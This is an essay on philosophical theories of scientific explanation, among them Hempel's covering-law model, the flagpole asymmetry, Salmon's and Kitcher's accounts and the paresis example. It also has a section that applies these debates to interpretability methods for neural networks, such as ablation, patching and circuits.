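# What Counts as Explaining a Complex System's Behaviour: Covering Laws, Causal Networks and the Pragmatic Account

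## What a theory of explanation has to settle

A scientific explanation is an account of why something happened or why some regularity holds. For example, the impact of a large asteroid explains the extinction of the dinosaurs, and Newton's laws explain why bodies near the ground fall as Galileo found they do. Philosophers of science ask what makes a set of true statements an explanation, and they have mostly studied small cases, such as a flagpole and its shadow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, modern discussion begins with Carl Hempel's covering-law account, in which explaining a fact means deriving it from laws and particular conditions. The same question now arises for artificial neural networks, because researchers can read every number inside these programs but still struggle to explain their behaviour.

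### Explaining, describing, predicting, justifying

A description can be accurate without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bird guidebook, which lists a species' markings and size but doesn't tell a biologist why the species looks or behaves as it does. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) made the same distinction in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* by contrasting the question "why?" with the question "what?".

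Prediction is harder to separate from explanation. A commuter who has noticed that the 8.15 runs late on Mondays can predict next Monday's delay without knowing why it happens. Yet Hempel and Oppenheim hold that prediction and explanation share one logical form and differ only in timing. On their account, deriving an event from laws and earlier conditions explains it if we already know it has occurred, and predicts it if we do the derivation beforehand. They could reject the commuter's case because "the 8.15 is late on Mondays" is not a law, but their account then depends heavily on what counts as a law.

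Some why-questions ask for evidence, as when a forecaster announces that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and a listener asks why he should believe it. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel distinguished these "reason-seeking" questions from explanation-seeking ones, though he thought that an adequate explanation of a fact must also supply grounds for believing it. Grounds for believing a fact need not explain it. A man's chest pains may be good evidence that he died of a heart attack, but they did not kill him. Other why-questions ask someone to justify a decision. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon (1978), an employee gets a larger raise than another, and the justification is that her employer had been paying her less than a man in the same kind of job.

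### Explanandum, explanans and law

The explanandum is the fact or regularity that calls for an explanation, and the explanans is whatever someone cites to explain it. Hempel and Oppenheim applied both terms only to sentences, so their explanandum was the sentence describing the phenomenon. It is simpler to use the word for the fact itself. Either way, the explanandum needs to be stated in full. Hempel pointed out that a request to explain the northern lights has no clear meaning until the speaker says which fact about them is puzzling, for example that they appear mostly at high latitudes or that they peak when sunspots do.

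Hempel's worked example comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who was washing dishes. Dewey took glass tumblers out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, stopped, and then shrank back inside. The explanandum is that the bubbles grew and then receded. The explanans combines particular facts with general laws. The facts are that the glass was hot, the plate was wet with soapy water, and each tumbler had trapped cool air. The laws describe how gases expand, how heat passes between bodies and how soap film stretches. The hot glass warmed the air, which expanded and pushed the film outwards, and when the glass and air cooled, the film went back. Hempel argued that without the gas laws, the warming of the air would merely have happened before the bubbles grew.

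A regularity is a pattern that holds in all or nearly all cases, and a law is a regularity that does not hold by accident. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law. "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may be just as true, but it cannot explain why a particular member is bald. To separate the two, Hempel borrowed a test from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which is whether the statement supports claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. The gas law supports the claim that the oxygen in this cylinder would have expanded had someone heated it at constant pressure, but the statement about the school board does not support the claim that Robert Crocker would have been bald had he joined. Hempel admitted that this test does not define a law for anyone who finds "would have" as obscure as "law", and that defining laws by their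 power to explain would be circular.

Hempel's empiricism kept him from simply saying that explanations cite causes. Empiricists admit a concept into science only where observation gives it a clear content, and causation, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, "heads the anti-realist's list of metaphysically suspect concepts". Someone who strikes a match sees the striking and then the flame, but doesn't see the one compel the other. Striking more matches doesn't help, because no finite number of observations can show that a regularity holds of necessity, a difficulty that goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century. So Hempel and Oppenheim read "cause" as shorthand for regularity. On their reading, certain conditions jointly cause an event if, whenever conditions of that kind occur, an event of that kind follows.

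### Direction, omission and the person asking

The theories that followed disagree about what gives an explanation its direction, how much it may leave out, and which parts of it depend on who is asking.

The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger used a pendulum to raise the problem of direction in explanation. For small swings, the period T and the length L obey the law T = 2π√(L/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so a pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds to swing out and back. The same law can be rearranged as L = g(T/2π)², which gives the length from a measured period. Both calculations are sound, but the length explains the period, while hardly anyone would accept the period as an explanation of the length. This is called the asymmetry of explanation. Since the equation allows calculation in both directions, a theory of explanation has to find the source of the asymmetry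 elsewhere.

Explanations outside textbooks normally leave things out. People accept the explanation that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, although it mentions no law and too few of the circumstances for anyone to have predicted the accident from it. Hempel and Oppenheim classed such explanations as incomplete. They allowed that a speaker can sometimes fill the gap on request, as when someone says that a lump of sugar disappeared because it was put into hot tea, but thought that in many other cases nobody could. On their view, the everyday explanation's force depends on a fuller derivation. A critic can answer that it explains perfectly well as it stands, and that philosophers invented the fuller derivation.

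It is common ground that whether an explanation enlightens someone depends on who is asking. General relativity's explanation of why starlight bends near the sun enlightens a physicist and baffles most other people. Hempel and Salmon accepted this but denied that interests or context affect whether an explanation is correct. If the police attribute a road accident to speed and ice, a highway engineer may still ask why it happened and want to hear about the bend. Defenders of the traditional view say that the engineer has asked about a different explanandum, and that once the question is fixed, the answer no longer varies with the audience. Bas van Fraassen, whose constructive empiricism requires only that a theory be right about what people can observe, held that context also determines what kind of reason counts as an answer.

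### Complex systems

In the autumn of 1946 American cotton prices fell so steeply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended trading. Newspapers traced the fall to one large speculator in New Orleans who feared his holdings were too big and began to sell; smaller speculators panicked and followed. The case comes from Hempel and Oppenheim, and the market in it is complex in the sense that matters for explanation. It has many interacting parts. It can be described at several levels, as traders with their fears and holdings or as supply, demand and price. Nobody could have inferred the crash from a list of the traders and what each of them owned, because it came from how they reacted to one another. Living things are complex in the same way. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give the example of a nerve cell firing,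 which is a single simple activity at one level and the opening and closing of ion channels at the level below. Each level has its own mechanism, meaning parts and activities that together produce the phenomenon, and Williams and colleagues see no reason to call the lower one more real.

### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. In a language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, the program first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Successive layers revise these lists, and the model uses the final list to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the stored numbers that determine how each layer revises the lists, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are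 the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input.

Training sets a network's weights, starting from random values, so nobody chooses them by hand. At each step, the network processes a stretch of text, and the training algorithm measures how much probability the network gave to the token that came next. The algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. People therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

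Most language models are transformers, a design in which each component adds its output to a running total. Leaving aside some rescaling, the state after n components is

h = h₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where h₀ represents the input and each c is one component's contribution. The tidy sum is a little misleading, since later components take the running total as their input: a change to c₃ also changes c₄ and everything after it.

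Because the contributions add up, the two basic experiments are easy to state. In ablation, a researcher removes one component's contribution and measures how the output changes. If M is some score, such as the probability of the token "Rome", the component's effect is M in the normal run minus M in the altered run. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image-recognition network, points out that the researcher may replace the contribution with zeros, an average over many inputs or a value from some other input, and that the outcome can depend on this choice.

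In patching, the researcher replaces an activation with one from the same place in a run on a different, carefully chosen input. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two matching sentences about where landmarks stand. The model completes the Eiffel Tower sentence with "Paris" and the Colosseum sentence with "Rome". The researchers run the first sentence and save the state at layer 20 above the token "Tower". They then run the Colosseum sentence with that state pasted in at the same layer, and the model continues with "Paris". Researchers can also read a state without changing it by finding the tokens closest to it. Here, that reading ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, so it alone would have been a poor guide to the effect of moving the state.

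*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of how language models process code, passes on the advice to treat a successful patch as evidence of causal contribution under one specified setup, not as a complete account of the model's algorithm. The patch may work by activating a pathway that is inactive in normal use.

Researchers describe what they find in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that they take to represent something in the input or output. The simplest case would be a single unit, or neuron, that becomes active whenever the text contains the word "blue" and shifts the output towards blue things when a researcher increases its activity. Real neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers mostly look for patterns spread over many of them. Williams and colleagues complain that "feature" is also used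 for the thing represented, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. It is clearer to use the word only for the pattern.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that someone claims carries out a particular behaviour. One of the best understood circuits continues repeated sequences. After A B C A B the obvious next token is C, and a small two-layer transformer can predict it using a pair of components. The earlier component copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. When the model processes the second B, the later component attends to that position and makes its token, C, a more likely prediction. Researchers can test whether a proposed circuit is necessary by ablating it and checking whether the behaviour degrades. They can test whether it is sufficient by replacing all activations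 outside it with those from an input that doesn't call for the behaviour, and checking whether the circuit still produces it.

### Why the weights are not enough

Someone who has all the weights can compute the network's output for any input. A printout of the weights still resembles the bird guidebook, though none of the works named above makes this comparison. Every entry is correct, but a reader cannot learn from the entries why the model answers "Rome". Unlike the guidebook, the printout lets the reader derive the answer by arithmetic, but the arithmetic uses all the weights without distinguishing those that make a difference to "Rome" from those that don't.

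To get further, a researcher has to group the numbers into parts with recognisable jobs, but neither the weights nor the network's behaviour determines the grouping. Individual neurons and weights often don't correspond to any such job, and two networks can give identical answers by different computations, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Methods that extract features automatically return more or fewer features, finer or coarser, depending on the experimenter's settings. Many researchers consider this a defect because they assume there is one true decomposition. Williams and colleagues reject that assumption, arguing that the better decomposition may differ between a researcher who wants to control outputs and one who wants to detect deception. Their argument is philosophical and relies on an analogy with biology, so a uniquely good decomposition might still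 turn up.

Even when researchers agree on a system's parts, they still have to settle how much an explanation can leave out. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour. They give no reference for that range. If it is roughly right, a researcher who offers a circuit as the explanation typically leaves at least a fifth of the variation unexplained, and needs a reason to think that the rest does not matter.

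## The flagpole's shadow and the covering-law account

A vertical flagpole 12 metres tall stands on level ground, with the sun 35 degrees above the horizon. Its shadow is about 17.1 metres long, and the pole's height, the sun's position and the fact that light travels in straight lines explain why. Someone who knew the shadow's length and the sun's position could use the same fact about light to calculate the pole's height, but hardly anyone would say that the shadow explains why the pole is 12 metres tall. The example goes back to Sylvain Bromberger and became a standard objection to the strictest form of Hempel's account, the deductive-nomological model, in which an explanation is a deduction from laws ("nomological" means roughly "lawful").

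### The four conditions

Hempel and Oppenheim stated the model as four conditions that any sound explanation has to meet. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain general laws, and the derivation must actually need them, so a law that someone tacks on to an argument that works without it does not count. The explanans must have empirical content, which means that observation or experiment could test it, at least in principle. And the explanans must be true. The result is an argument of the form

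C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ; L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ; therefore E

where the Cs describe particular conditions, the Ls are laws and E is the explanandum.

An explanation need not include statements of antecedent conditions (the Cs). Astronomers explain the regular motions of double stars from the laws of celestial mechanics alone, and Hempel and Oppenheim wanted to count that derivation as an explanation. They also admitted that the requirement of empirical content is redundant, since premises that entail an observable fact can be tested against that fact. They listed it anyway because some arguments offered as explanations in the natural and social sciences fail to meet it.

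Hempel and Oppenheim required the explanans to be true, not just strongly supported by evidence, even though scientists never have more than evidence to go on. Suppose scientists accept an explanation on good evidence and later discover that its premises are false. If strong support were enough, the explanation would have been correct for some years and then stopped being correct. Hempel and Oppenheim found it more natural to say that it had never been correct, although people once had good reason to think it was.

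The idea behind the conditions is easiest to see when the event is surprising. When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, and the glass expands, leaving more room inside, so the mercury's surface sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. Anyone who knew the laws of expansion, and that glass conducts heat poorly, would have expected the drop. Hempel thought all explanation works this way. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that the argument shows that the phenomenon "was to be expected" given the circumstances and the laws, and that this is how it lets us understand why the phenomenon occurred. Salmon called this idea nomic expectability, meaning expectability on the basis of laws.

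### Running the law backwards

The ray of sunlight that just grazes the top of the flagpole reaches the ground at the tip of the shadow. The pole, the shadow and the ray therefore form a right-angled triangle, and if h is the height of the pole, s the length of the shadow and θ the angle of the sun, then tan θ = h/s. So

s = h / tan θ = 12 / tan 35° ≈ 17.1 metres.

This derivation meets all four conditions. The length of the shadow follows from the premises, and it would not follow without the law about light. We can test the premises by measurement, and we assume they are true.

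Now take the shadow as given. The same equation yields

h = s × tan θ ≈ 17.14 × 0.700 ≈ 12.0 metres.

The pole's height follows just as strictly from its shadow, the derivation needs the same law, and the premises are still testable and true. This backward derivation also makes the height expectable, since a surveyor who could see the shadow but not the pole would have every reason to expect a pole of 12 metres.

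Jansson (2015) argues in *Explanatory Asymmetries* that a defender cannot solve the problem just by being stricter about what counts as a law. Jansson points out that the equation itself is not a law of any theory. It follows from the law that light travels in straight lines, but only with further assumptions, such as that there is a light source. If that law is genuine and its conditions hold when someone derives the shadow from the pole, the same is true when someone derives the pole from the shadow.

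The obvious explanation of the difference, which Salmon gives in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, is that the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round. Hempel and Oppenheim could not simply adopt it, because they read "cause" as shorthand for regularity. Whenever an upright pole on level ground casts a 17.1-metre shadow with the sun at 35 degrees, the pole is 12 metres tall. So on their reading, the shadow's length and the sun's angle jointly cause the pole's height, unless causes must precede their effects. The flagpole is therefore as much a problem for the regularity view of causation as for the covering-law model that relies on it.

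### Birth control pills and hexed salt

In the flagpole case, the premises are relevant to the conclusion but use an effect to explain its cause. In other counterexamples, the premises are irrelevant to the conclusion. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) gave the example of John Jones, who has regularly taken his wife's birth control pills for a year. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy. These premises entail that Jones has avoided pregnancy, but the pills are not part of the reason he did.

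Salmon had first noticed the problem in statistical explanations. Almost all colds clear up within a week of the patient's taking vitamin C, but they clear up about as often without it. He assumed that strict deductions were immune until Henry Kyburg gave him a counterexample. Someone casts a dissolving spell over a sample of table salt and puts it in water. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so the sample dissolves. The generalisation is true only because all table salt dissolves in water, with or without a spell.

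These generalisations hold without exception, and they pass the test that the generalisation about the bald school board failed, since a different sample would also have dissolved if someone had cast the spell on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that anyone who denies that they are laws needs a principled reason, and no definition of a law has won general acceptance. An older entry in the encyclopedia, *Scientific Explanation*, considers whether the model needs a definition, as long as people agree about particular cases. That may be enough for gases and school boards, but it doesn't help much with the pills, because the two sides would disagree about whether that generalisation is a law.

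Salmon's own diagnosis goes back to expectability. Jones's failure to become pregnant was to be expected, but it was to be expected anyway:

P(no pregnancy | man who takes the pills) = P(no pregnancy | man) = 1

The birth control pills do not change the probability that Jones will become pregnant. Salmon adds that because Jones was taking his wife's pills, his doing so may do much to explain her pregnancy.

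The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Salmon's later remark that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". People use arguments to establish conclusions, and a valid deduction remains valid whatever premises are added. Adding "the flagpole is white" to the calculation above still gives a shadow of 17.1 metres. But citing a fact in an explanation implies that it made a difference, so a person who says that the shadow is 17.1 metres long because the pole is 12 metres tall and white wrongly implies that the colour affects the length. Salmon concluded that explanations are not arguments.

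That conclusion may be too strong. A defender of Hempel could still hold that explanations are arguments but ban irrelevant premises, for instance by forbidding the use of a law about hexed salt when a law about salt would do. The rule would need careful drafting, because in its crudest form it would also forbid explaining that a wire conducts electricity because it is copper, since a law about all metals would do. Still, Salmon himself accepted that some technical device can keep irrelevant premises out of deductive explanations.

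Even a perfect filter for irrelevance would not solve the problem of asymmetry in the flagpole case. The length of the shadow is highly relevant to the height of the pole, in the sense that learning the length changes how probable each height is. Relevance of this kind is always symmetric, because if A raises the probability of B, then B raises the probability of A.

A different defence is that the four conditions were only necessary, so examples that meet them without explaining anything are no objection. Salmon answered that the 1948 paper also gave a full definition of deductive explanation, with conditions meant to be jointly sufficient, and that his deductive examples satisfy it. A defender can give up the definition, but the account is then incomplete until someone says what else an explanation needs.

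### Accepting that the shadow explains the pole

Another response is to accept that the backward derivation does explain the pole's height, however odd that sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a reply of this sort about the planets. We can use Newton's laws to calculate the planets' positions a century from now from their present positions, velocities and masses, and we can also use them to calculate the present positions from the future ones and the velocities at that time. The laws favour neither calculation, so perhaps fundamental physics gives no ground for calling only one of them an explanation, and people's preference for reasoning from earlier to later is just a habit.

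The reply has some appeal for the planets, but much less for flagpoles. Someone cut the pole to 12 metres and put it up, and it would still be 12 metres tall even if the sky had been overcast ever since. Accepting the reply would also blur the distinction Hempel drew between asking why something is so and asking why anyone should believe it. The shadow is excellent evidence for the pole's height. If that were enough to explain the height, every sound deduction from a law would count as an explanation, and there would be no reason to separate the two questions. Van Fraassen invented a story in which a tower's shadow helps to explain its height, but the story depends on a builder who wanted a shadow of that length, and the calculation above involves no such builder.

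### Requiring causes to come first

Perhaps the model only needs a rule that the explaining facts cannot come after the event. Astronomers can derive a lunar eclipse from the positions of the earth, sun and moon a week before it or a week after it, but hardly anyone would accept the later positions as an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim called the particular facts in an explanans "antecedent conditions" and said that these obtain before the event or at the same time. But none of the model's four conditions for an explanation requires this, and Salmon reports that Hempel declined to add such a rule when he returned to the question in 1965.

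Such a rule would deal with the eclipse. It would also deal with the flagpole, but only on a technicality. Light takes about 70 billionths of a second to travel the 21 metres from the top of the pole to the tip of the shadow, so the shadow depends on the pole as it was a moment earlier, and deriving the pole's height from the shadow means reasoning from later to earlier. Since poles keep their height, we can easily get round this by adding the premise that nobody has altered the pole since the morning. We can then derive the pole's height this afternoon from this morning's shadow. The shadow is now earlier than the height we derive from it, but it still doesn't explain that height.

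Laws that relate quantities at a single time are even harder for the rule to handle. A pendulum has its length and its period over the same stretch of time. In Newton's theory, the gravity of a distant mass M gives a body an acceleration a = GM/r², where r is the distance between them at that same instant and G is a constant. Jansson gives this as another asymmetric pair. The sun's mass helps to explain a planet's acceleration, but the acceleration doesn't explain the sun's mass, even though astronomers can use it to calculate that mass. If the explanans must be strictly earlier, the rule excludes good explanations as well as bad ones, including the explanation of a pendulum's period by its length. If the explanans may be simultaneous, the rule no longer excludes the backward derivations.

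The rule does nothing about irrelevance either, since Jones took the pills first.

### Kitcher's unified patterns

Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), kept Hempel's view that explanations are derivations but denied that a derivation can be judged on its own. In his account, a derivation explains if it belongs to the set of derivations that best unifies everything scientists accept at the time.

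Kitcher compares these sets by their argument patterns. A pattern is an argument with letters in place of some of its words, together with instructions for filling in the letters and a note of how each line follows from the others. For example, "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle cell anaemia" (homozygous organisms have two copies of the same allele, or gene variant) is an instance of "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", where A must be the name of an allele and P the name of a trait. A set of derivations unifies better if it uses fewer patterns, reaches more conclusions, and has more stringent patterns, meaning ones that put tighter limits on what can replace the letters. Stringency matters because a pattern that allowed almost any substitution could cover almost any argument, so reusing it would unify nothing.

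The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out how Kitcher's unification account handles shadows. Scientists already use a pattern that derives the size of a thing from its origin and later history, whether it is a flagpole, a mountain, a star or an organism. Adding a pattern that derives size from shadows would increase the number of patterns without yielding any new conclusions, because the origin pattern already covers the size of everything. Replacing the origin pattern with the shadow pattern would keep the number of patterns the same but lose many conclusions, because many things cast no usable shadow. Either way the set would unify less well, so deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow does not explain the height.

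Kitcher makes the same claim about irrelevance. In the salt example, a pattern that starts from the spell would cover only hexed salt. Ordinary salt dissolves too, so anyone using that pattern would have to add another for ordinary salt or leave its dissolving unexplained. A single pattern that starts from the composition of salt would cover both.

If Kitcher's argument works, it gives Hempel's followers what they wanted, a direction for explanation that doesn't depend on causation. Kitcher reverses the usual order by arguing that people learn to call poles the causes of shadows because earlier generations, in trying to unify their beliefs, settled on explaining shadows in terms of poles.

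The main objection to Kitcher's theory again concerns the planets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which follows a 1992 paper by the philosopher Eric Barnes, there are just as many derivations from the planets' future to their present as from their present to their future. Both use the same laws and the same kinds of premise, so the two patterns unify equally well. But people ordinarily think that the planets' present state causes and explains their later one, and not the reverse. Kitcher could have replied that physics contains no real difference between the two directions. But he had claimed that his theory recovers ordinary judgements about cause and effect, which it fails to do in this case.

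Kitcher himself worried that, for any unwanted derivation, an opponent might gerrymander a set of patterns that includes it and scores as well as the sensible set. He also conceded that his criteria can conflict, as when one set has fewer patterns and another has more stringent ones. He hoped that some further set would always combine the merits of both, but said he did not know whether this was true.

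The reasoning about shadows is also strange because it depends on how many other things in the universe lack shadows. If every object stood permanently under a lamp at a known angle, the shadow pattern would yield far more conclusions and the comparison would be much closer. It is hard to believe that this would bring shadows any nearer to explaining the heights of flagpoles.

### What the case refutes

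The flagpole and the pills refute the claim that deriving a fact from true laws and particular conditions is enough to explain it. They do not show that explanations can do without laws, since every good explanation in this section cites a law or tacitly relies on one. A critic who thinks that people can explain things without laws needs other examples, such as a mayor's illness that nobody could have predicted. The two examples also do not count against the textbook derivations that first made the model attractive. Bohr's derivation of the frequencies of light in the hydrogen spectrum, which Kitcher lists among those derivations, still looks just as explanatory.

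These cases count more against expectability than against lawfulness. Salmon noticed in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* that Hempel began an essay by saying that to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected, but ended it by saying that to explain an event is to show that it fits into a network of laws. Salmon credits Peter Railton with showing that an event can fit into such a network without being expectable. The decay of a particular radioactive atom may be very improbable, so nobody should have expected it, yet physicists know the statistical law that governs it. Railton proposed to keep the law and drop expectability. The pills also count against expectability, since Jones's not becoming pregnant was completely predictable and the prediction explained nothing. Fitting events into a network of laws is still not enough, because deriving the pole's height from its shadow fits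 the pole into the network too. Salmon suggested a network of causes instead.

Philosophers still dispute whether the missing ingredient has to be causation. Causes are attractive because they have a direction. But Jansson points out that the causal solution works only if causal information is the only kind that explains. If some explanations are not causal, as many philosophers now accept, the solution shows only that the backward derivation is not a causal explanation. It could still be an explanation of another kind.

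Philosophers have tried several times to find the direction of explanation in the laws themselves. Bromberger's own attempt relied on the fact that a pendulum at rest still has a length but has no period. Salmon judged that Paul Teller's 1974 critique had shown that this attempt fails even for the cases it was meant to cover. In 1976, Evan Jobe tried to capture the asymmetry within the deductive-nomological framework, but *Two Flagpoles are More Paradoxical than One* (1978) argues that his idea, though ingenious, does not work.

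Jansson's more recent proposal is based on what happens when the law does not apply. The equation for the flagpole holds only while there is a source of light. At night, the shadow is gone but the pole is still 12 metres tall. The length of the shadow therefore depends on whether the conditions for using the law hold, while the height of the pole does not. She argues that nobody needs a theory of causation to know this, because anyone can observe that a flagpole stays the same height after sunset. Her test and the best-known causal alternative both depend on claims about what would happen if things were different, which Hempel was reluctant to take for granted. On the causal alternative, the pole explains the shadow because changing the pole would change the shadow and not the other way round.

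## The mayor with paresis and incomplete explanations

A mayor develops paresis, a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain. His doctor explains the paresis by saying that he had untreated syphilis for years. Only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, but few of them do, so anyone who had known of the mayor's infection should have predicted that he would not get it. The case comes from the philosopher Michael Scriven. In his account of it, Hempel says that "quite a small percentage" of syphilitics develop paresis, and van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, refers to a low percentage. The argument only requires a figure below half, which makes paresis less likely than not.

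The flagpole showed that a derivation from laws can fail to explain, and the mayor's illness seems to show that an explanation can succeed without making the event expectable. Scriven's second case seems to need no laws at all. You reach for a dictionary, your knee catches the edge of the table, and a bottle of ink tips over and ruins the carpet. You explain the damage by saying that you knocked the ink over. Scriven remarked that a cave-man could give the same explanation with equal certainty, and that the discovery of the laws of elasticity and inertia has not made it more certain. It is also hard to state a law that would support the explanation. "Ink spills whenever someone knocks the table hard enough" has no exceptions only because "hard enough" means hard enough to spill the ink.

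### Ellipses, partial explanations and sketches

Hempel accepted that people talk this way, and he distinguished several ways an explanation can fall short of a full derivation. The mildest is ellipsis, where the speaker leaves out only what everyone takes for granted and could supply it if asked, as with the sugar lump in hot tea.

A partial explanation has a more serious gap. Hempel takes his example from Freud, who found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" among his notes for September. Freud was short of work and had a patient due on 20 October, so he concluded that he had been wishing September were over. Suppose it is a law that slips of the pen express strong wishes. This implies that any slip Freud made would express his wish somehow, but not that he would write that date in that place, so the explanation covers less than it appears to. An explanation sketch is vaguer still,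 an outline that needs filling in before anyone can test it.

Hempel also thought that some demands for completeness make no sense. Nobody could explain every aspect of the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79, since these include the path of every stream of lava and the present location of the victims' remains. Nor could anyone explain every fact and law that an explanation cites, because each new explanation would cite further ones. We can ask that an explanation cover the explanandum as stated. If someone heats a copper rod while stretching it, the heating is enough to explain why the rod got longer, but not why it got longer by two millimetres.

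Hempel applied the same point to the ink. If the explanandum is only that ink ran out of a full, open bottle when it tipped over, elementary fluid mechanics may be enough to derive it. If it is that the stain has a certain size and shape, no known law is enough, but "I knocked the table" doesn't explain the size and shape either. Most people mean something in between, and he saw no reason to doubt that scientists could keep adding laws and conditions to make the explanation more detailed.

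Hempel argued that the short sentence needs a law because without one it would merely report a sequence: the knee hit the table, the bottle tipped and the ink dripped. He read "q because p" as claiming that p is true and that q follows from p, together with laws the speaker need not specify and other conditions taken for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "hidden structure" argument because it attributes an unstated covering-law derivation to the sentence.

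Scriven thought that laws justify explanations but are not part of them. In an example that Salmon reports, a car radiator bursts because someone left the car out without antifreeze on a night when the temperature fell to 10°F. On Scriven's view, that explanation is already complete, and the speaker needs to cite the law that water expands when it freezes only if a listener doubts it. Hempel's own model treats the rules of logic similarly, since it requires a valid deduction but does not require the speaker to recite the rules. Hempel replied that short explanations omit particular facts as well as laws. For example, "The ice cube melted because it was floating in water at room temperature" does not mention that the water stayed warm for long enough. If omitted laws are only justification, omitted facts should be too, and the line between an explanation and its justification becomes arbitrary.

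### A law that nobody in the room knows

The cave-man has never heard of fluid mechanics, so it is hard to see how its laws could make his sentence explanatory to him. Hempel gave two answers. The first was that people can judge correctly without knowing the theory of what they are judging. An experienced gardener can estimate the area of a round flower bed without being able to define the area of a circle, and a mechanic can find the fault in an engine without knowing the laws behind the diagnosis. The second was that the cave-man is less certain than he looks. If he assumes that any opaque liquid will stain any cloth, he will wrongly expect mercury to stain a rug.

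The gardener shows that an unknown law could make the cave-man's sentence true, just as a jeweller who knows no chemistry can truly say that a ring is gold. But Hempel also claimed that explanations give understanding by showing that the event was to be expected, given the laws. The cave-man cannot learn that from a law he has never heard of. If he still understands why the carpet is ruined, his understanding must come from something else, perhaps just from knowing what the knee did to the table.

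A defender could say that the cave-man has a rough law in mind, for instance that knocked bottles fall over and spilt liquids leave stains. Hempel did say that we are familiar with such connections even when we cannot state them precisely. But he also used the mercury to show that the cave-man's generalisation is false, so it fails Hempel's own requirement of truth. The true law would meet that requirement, but the cave-man does not have it in mind, so it gives him no understanding.

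Hempel could still separate whether an explanation satisfies someone from whether it is correct. He mentions a man whose house went cold whenever he watched television in winter. The man was puzzled until someone told him that the television stood under the thermostat and was switching off the heating. This might have satisfied him even if he didn't know how thermostats work, but Hempel's models describe only what makes the explanation correct. This position is consistent, but it weakens the original argument for the model, which was that people come to understand an event by deriving it from laws.

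### A ticket in the Irish sweepstakes

Hempel objected more strongly to the mayor example than to the ink example. He denied that syphilis by itself explains paresis, because paresis so rarely follows it. He pointed out that only someone with a ticket can win first prize in the Irish sweepstakes, but we don't explain a man's win by saying that he bought a ticket.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the ticket does explain why the man won and his neighbour, who never enters, did not. It doesn't explain why he won and the other ticket-holders lost. Similarly, as van Fraassen observes, syphilis can explain why John got paresis and his brothers didn't, but not why John got it when most other syphilitics didn't. The doctor is right if the question compares the patient with people in general, while Hempel is right about the comparison with other syphilitics.

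One could also say that the doctor has given part of an explanation and that medicine will eventually find the rest. Hempel allowed that investigators sometimes learn part of the explanans only from the event they are explaining. When a bridge collapses, engineers may rule out overloading and external damage and find signs of metal fatigue, but they know only from the collapse that the fatigue was severe enough to cause it. Hempel did not see this as a problem, since anyone who had known how severe the fatigue was could have predicted the collapse. Perhaps the mayor likewise had some further weakness that would have made his illness predictable.

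Van Fraassen answers that this reply rests on faith that the world is deterministic, at least for objects as large as people. Most physicists have no such faith about radioactive decay, which he offers as a counterexample. Uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, so a single atom has about one chance in 6.5 billion of decaying in any given year. If it does decay, physicists say it did so because its atomic structure is unstable, and on the prevalent view there is no further fact to discover. If that counts as an explanation, then an explanation of an improbable event need not be part of a fuller account that would have made the event probable.

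### Penicillin and near-certainty

Hempel did allow explanations that fall short of certainty, as long as the probability was high. In his example, a patient who is also called John Jones recovers from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. No law says that penicillin always works, but a statistical law says that it usually does. The explanation runs:

P(recovery | streptococcus treated with penicillin) is close to 1; Jones had streptococcus and took penicillin; therefore, almost certainly, Jones recovered.

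Hempel called this inductive-statistical explanation. The words "almost certainly" describe how strongly the premises support the conclusion, which is simply that Jones recovered. The probability has to be high because the argument is supposed to show that his recovery was to be expected.

Suppose Jones had a penicillin-resistant strain. Such patients rarely recover, so a second argument of the same form makes it almost certain that he did not recover. The premises of both arguments are true of the same man. Deduction never creates this problem, because true premises cannot yield contradictory conclusions. Hempel gives another example from the weather at Stanford. If 95 per cent of November days there are warm and sunny, we would expect 27 November to be fine. But if the day before was cold and wet, and only 20 per cent of days that follow such weather are fine, we would not expect a fine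 day. Someone could therefore explain either outcome by choosing the statistic that fits it.

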